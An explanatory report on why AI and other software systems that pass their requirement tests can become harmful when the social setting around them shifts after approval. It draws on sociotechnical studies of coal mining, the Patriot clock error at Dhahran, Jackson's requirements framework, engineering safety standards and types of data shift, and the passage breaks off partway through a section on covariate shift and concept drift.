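# How AI systems that meet their requirements become harmful when society changes

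## What the argument says and which harms it covers

An AI system can meet every requirement its developers wrote and still do harm because the people, institutions or rules around it have changed since its approval. This matters to engineers, auditors and regulators, who spend much of their effort checking software against requirements. A functional requirement is a stated, testable demand on what a system must do, such as answering within two seconds or catching 95 of every 100 forged cheques. A system is compliant if it meets its stated requirements and the rules that applied when an organisation approved it, even if it is unsafe.

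Assurance means providing justified confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. Conventional software assurance consists mainly of checking software against requirements fixed in advance. That is enough for much software, such as a program that sorts names alphabetically, which works as well today as it did in 1995. But how well a program ranks patients, screens tenants or detects fraud in benefit claims depends on how people behave and what their records mean, and both can change while the code stays the same.

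### The coal face as a socio-technical system

The idea that a technology and its social setting form one system comes from research on British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist who had helped found the Tavistock Institute, and Ken Bamforth, a miner and fellow of the institute, published an article on how mechanisation had changed miners' work. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a guide to the article, small teams had worked short coal faces by hand, and the mechanised method replaced these with one very long face and broke up the social structure of the workers it was supposed to help. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, add that the machinery should in theory have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gains. The Tavistock researchers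 concluded that treating machines and miners separately could not restore the mine's efficiency. A socio-technical system, in the sense that grew out of their work, is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and customs through which it has its effects.

A later Tavistock study compared two coal faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, where both crews used the same cutting technology. Trist, Higgin and colleagues report the figures in *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their 1963 book. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own pay and a single task. On the other face, 41 men worked as one team, shared their pay equally and rotated among tasks and shifts, an arrangement known as composite working.

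The conventional face reached 78 per cent of its estimated potential output, or 67 per cent without an allowance for poorer haulage at that pit. The composite face reached 95 per cent. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0 per cent of their possible shifts, against 8.2 per cent on the composite one. About a third of the conventional crew's time went on side work, most of which one group had made for another. The men who undercut the coal, for instance, were paid by the yard and did not much mind leaving coal behind for the next shift to dig out.

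Management had not noticed a problem. The colliery manager and his deputy in charge of the seam had commended the face as a normal, well-established operation, because over the years they had come to regard its output as the natural level. A face can therefore meet its managers' standard even when judging it by that standard keeps them from seeing the loss.

One pair of coal faces is limited evidence, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. They also compared two ways of organising labour, not old machinery with new, so their result supports only the claim that the same technology gives different results under different social arrangements. The same work also compared how two adjacent composite faces responded to a change in conditions. Both used exactly the same technology, but the men on one mostly kept to a single main task,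 while those on the other rotated freely. When the load of coal and stone rose sharply, output suffered on both faces. Single days of absence doubled on the face with fixed tasks but hardly changed on the other.

A recent parallel comes from Duke University Hospital, which uses a machine-learning program, SepsisWatch, to help clinicians identify sepsis, a dangerous condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought about physicians' authority but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its outputs. Chen and Metcalf report that the program was effective partly because those staff adapted their routines around the disruption. They warn that in other settings a system can be "perfectly functional yet fail at the point of use".

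### The argument in five steps

The coal studies show that social arrangements affect what a technology does. The argument about compliant systems adds the passage of time.

1. Developers write requirements for a particular social setting, and rely on assumptions about it that they may never write down.
2. Testers check the system against those requirements, and it passes.
3. After approval the setting changes.
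4. The system behaves exactly as before, and the same behaviour now does harm.
5. No test fails, because the tests compare the system's behaviour with its requirements, and neither has changed.

A social assumption is an assumption about people, institutions or norms that must be true for the requirements to give acceptable results. A context shift is a change after approval that makes a social assumption false, or that changes what counts as acceptable.

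Suppose a city housing office uses software to rank homes for urgent repairs. The requirement is to put the homes with the most complaints at the top, and the social assumption is that tenants in the worst homes complain most. For three years that is roughly true. Then the city closes its telephone helpline and takes complaints only through an app. Older tenants, many of them in the coldest flats, stop complaining. The software still ranks homes correctly by complaints and would still pass all its approval tests, but the coldest flats fall to the bottom of the list.

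In this version, the meaning of the data has changed. A low count used to suggest a sound home, but now it may suggest a tenant without a smartphone. The setting could have changed in other ways. Another department might start using the ranking to decide which blocks to demolish. Tenants might learn that complaints bring repairs and complain more, creating a feedback loop in which each ranking changes the data used for the next. Or the council might decide that disabled tenants must come first, which would make a previously acceptable ranking unacceptable even with no change in who complains.

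The five steps show that such harm can happen and that a particular kind of checking will miss it, but not how often it happens. A passed test is still good evidence for as long as the assumptions behind it hold.

### How definitions of assurance widened

Whether an assessor would catch the housing office's problem depends on how the assessor defines a working system. MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, published one definition in June 2023. *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* describes assurance as a lifecycle process that provides justified confidence that a system can operate effectively, at acceptable levels of risk to its stakeholders. A system operates effectively if it meets its functional requirements with valid outputs. The repair software still does this after the helpline closes, so an assessor using this definition could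 object only to the risk to stakeholders.

In the same month, MITRE (2023) repeated the definition, which is based on requirements, in a reply to a US government agency that had asked for comments on AI accountability. The same reply also included a good reason to distrust the definition. MITRE quoted the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, which describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature". NIST explained that societal dynamics and human behaviour influence these systems, so risks and benefits can arise from who operates a system, how they use it, which other AI systems it interacts with and the social context around it. MITRE added that good performance may or may not lead to efficacy, because every system exists in some broader context.

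A year later, *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), also from MITRE, described assurance as a process of finding, assessing and managing risk so that a system operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders. It still required intended functions and valid outputs, but added that the outputs must help people achieve their goals. It also warned that AI risks can be emergent and can depend on how people and societies respond.

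The widest wording comes from *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a non-binding proposal by staff of the US defence department's AI office, MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. It defines harm as any undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes. This general definition replaces the list of harms in the military safety standard that the framework adapts. Kapusta and colleagues observe that much of the existing literature on risk does not address dangers short of direct physical injury. Ariel Kapusta also co-wrote the 2024 MITRE paper, so the change from one definition to the next reflects the thinking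 of a connected group of specialists more than a consensus of the field.

This report separates two kinds of damage in the defence definition. Mission harm is damage to the purpose for which an organisation runs the system. Societal harm is damage to groups, institutions or the public, including people who never use the system. One product can cause both. In 2016 US lawmakers required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. Technology vendors promised more efficient care. Chen and Metcalf report that the app made care delivery worse, which is mission harm. They also report that the aides, who are largely women of color, felt burdened, surveilled and sometimes criminalised, which is societal harm.

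A system can also cause societal harm without mission harm, as when it wins customers for its owner by weakening an institution everyone relies on. The difference matters in practice because an organisation has its own reasons to look for damage to its mission, but may have no one whose job is to look for damage to outsiders.

The argument holds even if effectiveness is defined widely, so that a system works only when it benefits its stakeholders. By that definition, the repair software stopped working on the day the helpline closed and was no longer compliant. But broad aims have to become tests before anyone can check them, and Robbins and colleagues themselves insist on testable requirements. "Repair the worst homes first" needs a measure of "worst", and the measure in the housing office's database is the number of complaints. The phrase "within its defined scope" has the same problem,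 because if the scope lists building types but leaves out the helpline, nobody has a reason to notice that the system is now outside it.

### Telling context shift from other causes

Not every harm from an approved system is a context shift. Four questions, asked in order, separate the main causes.

| Question | Answer that points to the cause | Cause | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system still do what its requirements state? | No | Malfunction | An update drops every complaint that tenants file on a Sunday |
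| Did someone deliberately trick the system or turn it to a harmful end? | Yes | Deliberate misuse | A contractor files hundreds of false complaints to win repair work |
| Would the same behaviour have done the same harm on the day of approval? | Yes | Flaw present at release | The helpline never served tenants who speak no English |
| Has a social assumption failed, or a standard moved, since approval, and would the harm end if the old state returned? | Yes | Context shift | The city closes the helpline |

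The borders between these categories are not always sharp. A contractor who files many false complaints is misusing the system. If every contractor starts doing this, the assumption that complaints are mostly honest has failed, which is a context shift. Causes can also combine, as when a weakness that was tolerable at release becomes serious once ten times as many people depend on the system.

A well-known health-care algorithm shows why it matters when a harm began. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the health systems took high cost as a sign of high need. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to receive the same score. The software predicted cost as specified, and nobody had to misuse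 it for the harm to occur. The gap in spending was older than the algorithm, so the scores did harm from the first day. The assumption that spending reflects need equally well for everyone had never been true, so no context shift took place.

The case is still useful to the argument because it shows that a system can meet its specification and do harm, but it doesn't show that a later change in society caused the harm. Mechanised coal mining is an example with the same limit, since the new method disrupted the miners' teams as soon as it was introduced.

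Deciding whether a flaw was present at release requires records from the time of approval, such as who complained or how much hospitals spent on which patients. An investigator who has only today's data can show that a system does harm but may be unable to tell whether it always did. Cases in which standards have changed are harder still, because the injury may be old even if people have only recently recognized it as one. The four questions classify harms by cause and don't settle who is to blame. For example, when a harm arises because a city closed a helpline, a competent developer might well have foreseen the closure.

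### The objection that many systems never worked

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many deployed AI systems do not work, although much writing on AI harm assumes they do. They say that critics who worry about the effects of working systems repeat the vendors' sales pitch, and they borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticism that overstates what a technology can do while attacking it.

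Their examples are convincing cases of systems that were flawed from the start, rather than sound systems that social change made harmful. MIDAS, an algorithm that the state of Michigan used to look for unemployment-benefit fraud, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the accused filed for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him two years later. Idaho set limits on assistance for disabled people with a formula whose makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense. ScaleFactor sold small businesses an AI replacement for their accountants, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand.

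Raji and colleagues took 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped compile. They sorted the failures into four types: impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face; engineering failures; failures that appear only after deployment; and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

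Their objection means the argument cannot presume that a system met its requirements. Anyone who blames a context shift must first show that the system once did its job, using test results or operating records rather than marketing claims. The software company Epic's sepsis model illustrates the risk of skipping that step. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and outside researchers found that its predictions fitted other hospital settings poorly. Raji and colleagues suggest that testing before deployment may have been insufficient, although the poor fit could also be blamed on a changed setting. The explanation chosen also matters to the people harmed, because existing law deals more readily with a product that does not work than with one that works but causes harm.

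The objection is also a reason not to assume that most AI harm comes from working systems, though it does not show that most comes from systems that fail. Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed, and they concentrated on faults in the product rather than faults in its environment that caused harm through it. Their cases therefore cannot show how often a working system does harm after its surroundings change. The cases also stop in 2021, so they provide little evidence of how well the systems that organisations have bought since then perform. If newer systems meet their specifications more often, the objection is weaker and the argument about context shift covers more cases.

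The disagreement is partly about what it means for a product to "work". Raji and colleagues list the hospital algorithm that favoured healthier patients among products that do not work, although it did what its specification asked. They admit that functionality is hard to define. A vendor's specification may be too weak for the problem, while defining functionality as "meeting stakeholder expectations" would make almost every ethical complaint a functional failure. They also count a product's inability to handle changing external conditions as a failure of the product. By that definition the repair software stopped working when the helpline closed, though by the definition used in conventional software assurance it still worked. Under either definition, the code and its test results are unchanged and the cold flats are a new harm.

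The point about timing still holds after this objection. Raji and colleagues want developers to assess their products honestly and explain their limits before release, and they mention tools for monitoring systems in use. Although honest assessment would have stopped many of the products in their collection, it would not have warned the housing office, whose software worked well for three years before the city closed the helpline.

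## Why passing tests depends on assumptions about the world

The housing office would not have discovered the problem through routine re-testing either. Under conventional software assurance, teams do not usually treat the closing of a telephone line as a reason to test.

### From requirements to re-testing

A project begins with requirements. Engineers number each one and link it to the corresponding design, code and tests, a practice known as traceability. They can follow these links to find the code at fault when the test for requirement 14 fails, or the code that no longer has a purpose when the customer drops that requirement.

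Verification and validation come next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, distinguishes them with two questions: did we build the system right, and did we build the right system? Verification compares the software with its specification, through tests, code review and occasionally mathematical proof. Validation compares the specification with what people need, so it requires knowledge of hospitals or housing that the code does not contain. Some needs never become tests. An essay in The Regulatory Review gives the example of security: one successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, but no test can prove that it has none, so engineers have to argue from the design that it is secure. Once the checks are complete, a manager or regulator approves the release.

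After release, engineers test a system again when they modify it. The 1990 software glossary of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines regression testing as selective retesting to confirm that modifications have had no unintended effects.

Even a change made by the vendor may not trigger new tests. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an updated configuration file, and a flaw in it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, including systems in hospitals, banks and airlines. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote paper by a software engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, summarizes the company's first explanation, which was that it had validated its last code release in February and had sent out only data that night. CrowdStrike made the file and could have tested it, but a change such as a helpline closure happens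 without the vendor's involvement.

Safety-critical industries do much more than this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, two specialists in critical systems, set out eight steps for a system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the sensors and the people involved.
2. State what effects the system is to have there.
3. Look for circumstances that could lead to harm.
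4. Write safety requirements.
5. Validate that these requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify the specification and the finished software against the requirements.
8. Make the overall case for putting the system into service.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of verification, although the industry uses fairly elementary methods for it. They trace all such accidents to requirements validation, and often to the steps before it. Their typical example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the manufacturer had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They give this example but no count of accidents. Aviation also has trained pilots and strict regulators, so the pattern may not carry over to a housing office. But it suggests that thoroughly checked software can still fail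 because its makers misjudged its surroundings.

### The relation between world, specification and requirement

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains how a program's success depends on its surroundings. He developed the framework with Pamela Zave, another specialist in software requirements. Zave dates their first joint paper on it to 1992 and recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood more basic issues. The framework separates three kinds of statement:

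- The requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to make true in the world. A lift, for example, should stop level with the floor.
- The specification, S, is a condition on what passes between the machine and the world. The controller must switch off the motor when a sensor turns on. The machine can meet S by itself.
- The domain assumptions, W, describe what is true of the world whatever the machine does, such as how far the lift travels after the motor stops.

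Jackson writes E, for environment, where a version of the framework from 2000 writes W, for world. With W, the relation between the three is:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means "entail". In every situation in which W and S are both true, R is true as well.

In Jackson's lift, the sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the car rises 14 inches instead, the controller still switches off the motor at the right moment and would pass every test of its specification, but passengers face a step of almost six inches.

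The lift is one case of a general result. If S alone does not guarantee R, then there is at least one possible situation in which S holds and R fails. W must be false in that situation, because W and S together guarantee R. The software there meets its specification, but an assumption about the world is false and the customer does not get the intended result. When an assumption is false, R may still hold by luck, but it is no longer guaranteed.

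A program that sorts names does not have this problem because its requirement concerns only its own output. But as Jackson notes, customers usually care about parts of the world that the machine affects only indirectly.

The housing office called its rule about complaints a requirement, but in Jackson's terms it is a specification (S), because the software can meet it alone. The requirement (R) is that the worst homes get repairs first, and meeting the specification guarantees this only if the assumption about who complains (W) is true. When auditors certify that such a system is compliant, they have usually checked S. Their finding applies to R only if someone has also checked W.

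### Three ways to lose the guarantee

| What changes | Effect on the relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world, for outside reasons | S holds, W is now false, and nothing guarantees R | The city closes the helpline |
| The world, because of the system | The same, but the system's own operation made W false | A navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street until it is slower than the main road |
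| The requirement | W and S still guarantee the old R, but people now want a different one | The council decides that disabled tenants must come first |

Jackson says that running a system may change its environment in ways that are very hard to predict, and that this is notoriously true of traffic patterns and of human habits and skills. In his view, W should describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, so the makers of the navigation app made a false forecast before release, and the later traffic revealed it. This matters for blame, because developers can reasonably be held responsible for forecasts that a competent person would have got right. It matters less to the residents of the quiet street, who need somebody to notice that the forecast has failed.

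A change in the requirement is harder to detect by watching the world. After the council's vote, every assumption about who complains may still hold, so an engineer who monitors those assumptions will find nothing wrong. A related problem arises if another department uses the repair ranking to choose blocks for demolition. That use has its own requirement, and nobody has worked out what would have to be true of the world for the ranking to meet it.

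### Programs embedded in the world

Engineers knew about these difficulties long before machine learning was common. In a 1980 paper, *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, the computer scientist Meir Lehman divided programs into three types. Some have a complete formal specification, such as a program that finds the lowest common multiple of two numbers. Others give a workable answer to a problem too large to solve exactly, such as playing chess. The third type, E-programs, mechanise a human or social activity, such as controlling air traffic or managing stock. An E-program becomes part of the world it models, so installing it changes the problem it was supposed to solve.

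Under Lehman's first law, a program of this kind must keep changing or become progressively less useful. Lehman later attributed this decline to assumptions about the world. A program's makers build in an unlimited number of them, most of them without noticing, and some become false as the world changes, even though the code itself does not wear out.

Lehman first based his laws on a few large systems, and later studies of open-source programs support some laws better than others. Programs also change because users ask for new features, so a long history of updates is weak evidence that old assumptions were causing harm. His account is most useful for explaining why approval needs to expire for some kinds of software and not for others.

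The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and for hazards that occur without a fault. ISO 26262, the older standard, deals with functional safety and covers malfunctions such as a short circuit in a brake controller. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in full in 2022, deals with "safety of the intended functionality". It covers cases in which every part works but the specification or the technology is not good enough for the situation. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a metal sign for an obstacle and brake hard on an empty motorway. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

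Engineers who follow ISO 21448 classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. They try to shrink the hazardous groups, above all the unknown one, and continue to watch for new hazards after the car is on sale. Bloomfield and Rushby group this approach with "operational design domains", the stated conditions under which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. Both mark out a region in which the system stays safe. The standard is good evidence that an industry can organise its work around harm from systems that have not broken down. However, it concerns road vehicles and physical injury, and engineers can reproduce most of its conditions, such as fog and road layout, on a test track.

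### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A US Army Patriot battery should have intercepted the missile but did not track it. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, published its investigation of the failure in 1992.

Patriot's engineers designed it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected batteries to move often to avoid detection, so they assumed each would run for only a few hours at a time. At Dhahran, the targets flew at about five times the speed of sound, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

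The Patriot system's clock counted tenths of a second, and its computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, and Patriot's 24-bit register cut off the remainder, losing about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The error reached 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks. The computer used the time to predict where a target would appear next and searched only around that position. For a Scud, an error of 0.34 seconds moved the search area by 687 metres, so the radar looked in the wrong part of the sky.

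The Patriot missile system's design assumptions included short running times and targets slower than Scud missiles. While these assumptions held, the error in the system's clock was too small to matter. At Dhahran the arithmetic was the same, but the system did not meet its requirement because the assumptions were false.

Patriot is an imperfect example, because the rounding error was in the software from the start and many engineers would simply call it a bug. The mathematician Robert Skeel also pointed out in 1992 that programmers had installed a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others, so errors that would once have cancelled out no longer did. The case is still best understood as a weakness that was harmless in Patriot's original setting and became deadly when that setting changed.

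The Army also had warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a marked shift in the search area after only eight hours of continuous running. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery that long. On 21 February the Patriot project office told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

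### Why social assumptions are harder to check

The assumption about Patriot's running time was easy to check once somebody thought of it, because an hour means the same to everyone and any clock can count the hours since the last restart. The assumption depended partly on people's decisions about how long to run the battery, but its failure was physically measurable.

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, divides statements about the world by how firmly they hold. Domain properties follow from natural laws and stay true. Domain hypotheses may turn out false, such as the claim that nobody uses a handbrake below minus 50 degrees. Expectations concern behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, for example that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. He warns that assumptions tend to be more likely than other statements to stop holding as the world changes. His running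 example is a controller that releases the handbrake whenever the engine speeds up. Starting the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so turning it on while parked on a hill would release the handbrake.

Social assumptions are harder to test than an air conditioner, partly because people rarely write them down. Shaw describes clients who leave out criteria they think insignificant, or values so familiar that they are not aware of holding them. She once visited a chemical plant where a new central control room gave the company less control than it expected. Experienced operators had been detecting trouble from smells and changes in sound as they walked through the plant. Nobody had listed these walks as part of the plant's safety, and they stopped when the operators moved into the control room.

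There is also often no agreed measure. Jackson points out that we can always tell whether somebody pressed a key, because engineers designed the keyboard to leave no doubt. But words such as "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. A surveyor, a landlord and a tenant may each interpret "a home in bad condition" differently, whereas "hours since restart" needs no interpretation.

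People may also disagree about what the setting ought to be. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) observes that legislation and court cases change the legal definition of discrimination, while advocacy and culture change social norms. Measurement cannot settle which definition is right. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that people continually negotiate what counts as relevant context, so no fixed description can capture it. If so, no list of social assumptions can be complete, although a short list of the most important ones may still be useful.

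Finally, people respond to the system. Tenants, judges and job applicants can learn how it works and adjust their behaviour to get a better result, unlike a lift brake, which wears with use but does not learn how its controller works.

Some social assumptions are still easy to check. A weekly count of complaints by channel and tenant age would have revealed the housing office's problem almost at once, though it was harder to know before the helpline closed that this was the count to keep.

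### The five abstraction traps

Programmers learn abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else, including the setting where it is used. Selbst and colleagues studied research on fairness in machine learning and described five "traps" that follow from this habit.

The framing trap is modelling too little of the system that produces the result. Courts in the United States use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. Its makers might promise that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if courts use certain thresholds. But if judges follow the software only some of the time, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others, the promise no longer holds. The promise relied on an assumption about how judges behave, which is part of W in Jackson's terms.

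The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of a social concept. A US guideline on hiring compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups, with 80 per cent as the threshold. Some researchers have used this figure as a definition of fairness, but in law it is only the first step, before considering whether the employer's test relates to the job and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology, for instance because the people affected are still arguing about what fairness requires.

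The portability trap is more directly relevant to changing settings. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine-learning tools encourage this by grouping problems by their mathematical form. A method that divides cases into two groups can be used to predict loan defaults, repeat offences or bad hires. Selbst and colleagues argue that a system designed properly for one social setting will not be portable to another, and that even two courts in the same country may differ too much to share one.

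The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed when a development project took them to West Africa. The engineers had allowed for different electrical sockets, but they had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how they would measure and pay for the electricity. Kroll and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which Boeing defended a new subsystem of the 737 MAX to regulators by citing its good record in a military tanker. The 737 MAX differed from the tanker in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about.

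In these examples, a technology moves from one place to another. A context shift is similar, except that the software stays in place and its setting changes. An organisation has an obvious reason to ask whether a system will suit local conditions when it buys one from abroad, but not when it has run the same system for ten years, even though its conditions may have changed just as much.

Engineers can reduce the problem to some extent by adapting a model to new data with techniques such as transfer learning. Selbst and colleagues argue that these techniques represent context only as a change in the statistical pattern of inputs and outcomes. Engineers might use them to correct for an older population of tenants, but they could not learn from the data that the council had changed its mind about who deserves help first.

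The ripple effect trap is the failure to see that a technology changes the behaviour and values of the group that receives it. After a court introduces risk scores, a judge may defer to them because they look rigorous, or may resist them as an intrusion by a private company. Judges may also use the scores differently in the first month than they do once they see them every day, so the results of a test run in that month may not hold later.

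Groups can also use a new technology in old quarrels. Selbst and colleagues cite sociologist Steve Barley's study of the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals. The scanner's technical specification would not have helped anyone predict that the machines would become a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run them and interpret the results.

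A ripple effect can change the requirement itself. US law recognises at least seven reasons for punishment, including retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation. A risk score used in sentencing measures how likely someone is to offend again, which is relevant mainly to one of these reasons, keeping dangerous people locked up. Judges who see the score in every case may come to give that reason more weight than the others. Selbst and colleagues present this as a possibility and call for more research into when technologies cause such shifts in values. They argue from examples and earlier sociology, which can help designers look for these effects but does not show how often they occur.

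Abstraction is also unavoidable. De Troya and colleagues note that a public employment service could not function if every caseworker and data scientist needed to know everything about each other's work. They therefore look for "misabstractions", which leave out a detail that matters, in the tender for a system that recommends jobs. A tender is a sensible place to look because officials use it to decide what the supplier will and won't have to consider.

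### What machine learning adds

Little in the argument so far depends on machine learning, since sorting homes by number of complaints takes a few lines of ordinary code. But Appendix B of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists 14 ways in which AI brings new or greater risks compared with traditional software, and these fall into three groups.

| What the difference concerns | Entries in NIST's list |
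|---|---|
| How the system learns and how engineers test it | Dependence on large and complex training data; changes during training that alter performance; sheer scale; statistical uncertainty in pre-trained models; unpredictable failures in large models; opacity; immature testing standards; difficulty in deciding what to test |
| How well the data fit the setting | Data that misrepresent the intended use; data that are stale or detached from their original context; more frequent maintenance because of drift |
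| What the system does to people and the environment | Loss of privacy when systems combine data; environmental cost of computing; side effects that statistical measures do not reveal |

The eight entries in the first row would matter even if society did not change. A chess program, for example, can be opaque and hard to test even though the rules of chess stay the same. These entries therefore do little to support the claim that social change makes compliant systems harmful, although writers on AI risk often mention the two problems together.

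Machine learning changes where a system's assumptions are. If a programmer writes a rule about complaints, a reviewer can see the word "complaints" and ask about it. A model that learns from ten years of repair records picks up whatever was true of tenants and helplines in those years, without anyone having to state it.

The mathematics of learning has the same dependence. Shaw describes the results of generative AI as "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In Valiant's theory, a developer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. Given enough examples and a pattern simple enough to learn, the learned rule will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, the developer can be 99 per cent sure of an error rate of 5 per cent or less. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from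 the same probability distribution as the examples. This condition is a demanding W, because it requires the future to resemble the past in every respect that affects the answer.

Developers of large neural networks seldom have a useful guarantee of this kind, but they rely on the same condition whenever they measure accuracy on cases set aside from the original data and expect similar accuracy in use.

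### Whether AI needs a new kind of assurance

Kroll and colleagues say that people who worry about AI often wrongly assume that traditional safety concepts will not work for it. Safety engineers have long known that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because accidents arise from how components, people and organisations interact. In this view, a model's benchmark score matters but is not enough to show that the system using it is safe, just as the strength of a bolt is not enough to show that a bridge is safe.

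In the same article, Kroll and colleagues maintain that the risks behind disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them because of social, political and economic pressures. Dhahran fits this description, at least in the two weeks before the attack. This complicates the argument about changing settings, because if most harm follows the same pattern, managers who listen to bad news will help more than better lists of assumptions. But the article's cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations acted on a warning in time, or how often nobody knew of the risk.

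Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, likewise hold that established principles apply to AI. They want engineers to aim for the "safe use of AI" more than for "safe AI", by treating the model as a part that nobody can fully trust and surrounding it with independent checks. They accept that AI systems may become so deeply embedded in society that the boundary of the system is wider than its designers expect. An independent check on the repair software would have to compare its ranking with the condition of actual homes, because a second program reading the same complaints would make the same mistake.

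Shaw sees a larger break between traditional software engineering, which builds confidence through rigorous reasoning, and language models, whose statistical basis limits any assurance about their results to statements of probability. She adds that the unwritten knowledge people rely on leaves only faint traces in training data. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) says that AI strains existing safety practice through its opacity and its "under-specificity", the gap between what people want from a system and the specification that developers actually use.

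The two sides agree more than they seem to. Shaw's main complaint is that most methods of software assurance concentrate on code specifications and neglect whether a system is fit for its purpose. That was true before generative AI, and she hopes that AI will force engineers to deal with it. Her proposed framework would treat techniques for AI the same way as other assurance techniques. Kroll and colleagues could accept most of this. The two sides disagree about whether uncertainty inside the model is a new kind of problem, but context shifts are a problem either way, because they can cause a program to fail even when its makers understand it completely.

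General-purpose models are the best reason to think something has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the developer of such a model can hardly carry out the first five of their eight steps, because those steps depend on a setting the developer doesn't know. The work falls to whoever builds an application from the model. But according to Habli, organisations that deploy general-purpose AI often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to judge how likely harm is. As a result, often nobody both knows the setting and can properly examine the model. Aviation avoids this problem because the US regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, so it examines a piece of software in the specific function it performs on a particular aircraft.

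## When people's behaviour changes what the data mean

After the city closes its helpline, the housing office's software still receives a complaint count for every home, in the usual format and range. Only the link between the count and the home's condition has changed. Statisticians have names for such changes, and the names are useful because some changes are much harder to detect than others.

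### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x stand for a system's input, such as the number of complaints, and y for the fact it is meant to judge, such as whether the home is in bad condition. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of Toronto hospitals, define a data shift as a change in the joint distribution p(x, y), which is how often each combination of input and fact occurs. They list changes in clinical practice and in payment incentives among the causes. The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

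p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y) is how common the fact is. The term p(y | x) is the probability of the fact given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of the input given the fact.

| Type | In symbols | In the housing office | Can a monitor detect it without fresh labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) changes, p(y \| x) stays the same | The city buys older blocks that draw more complaints, but ten complaints still mean what they used to | Yes |
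| Label shift | p(y) changes, p(x \| y) stays the same | A hard winter damages more homes, and tenants of damaged homes complain as often as such tenants always did | Usually, if p(x \| y) really has stayed the same |
| Concept drift | p(y \| x) changes | The helpline closes, and a count of zero no longer suggests a sound home | Only if the inputs happen to change too |

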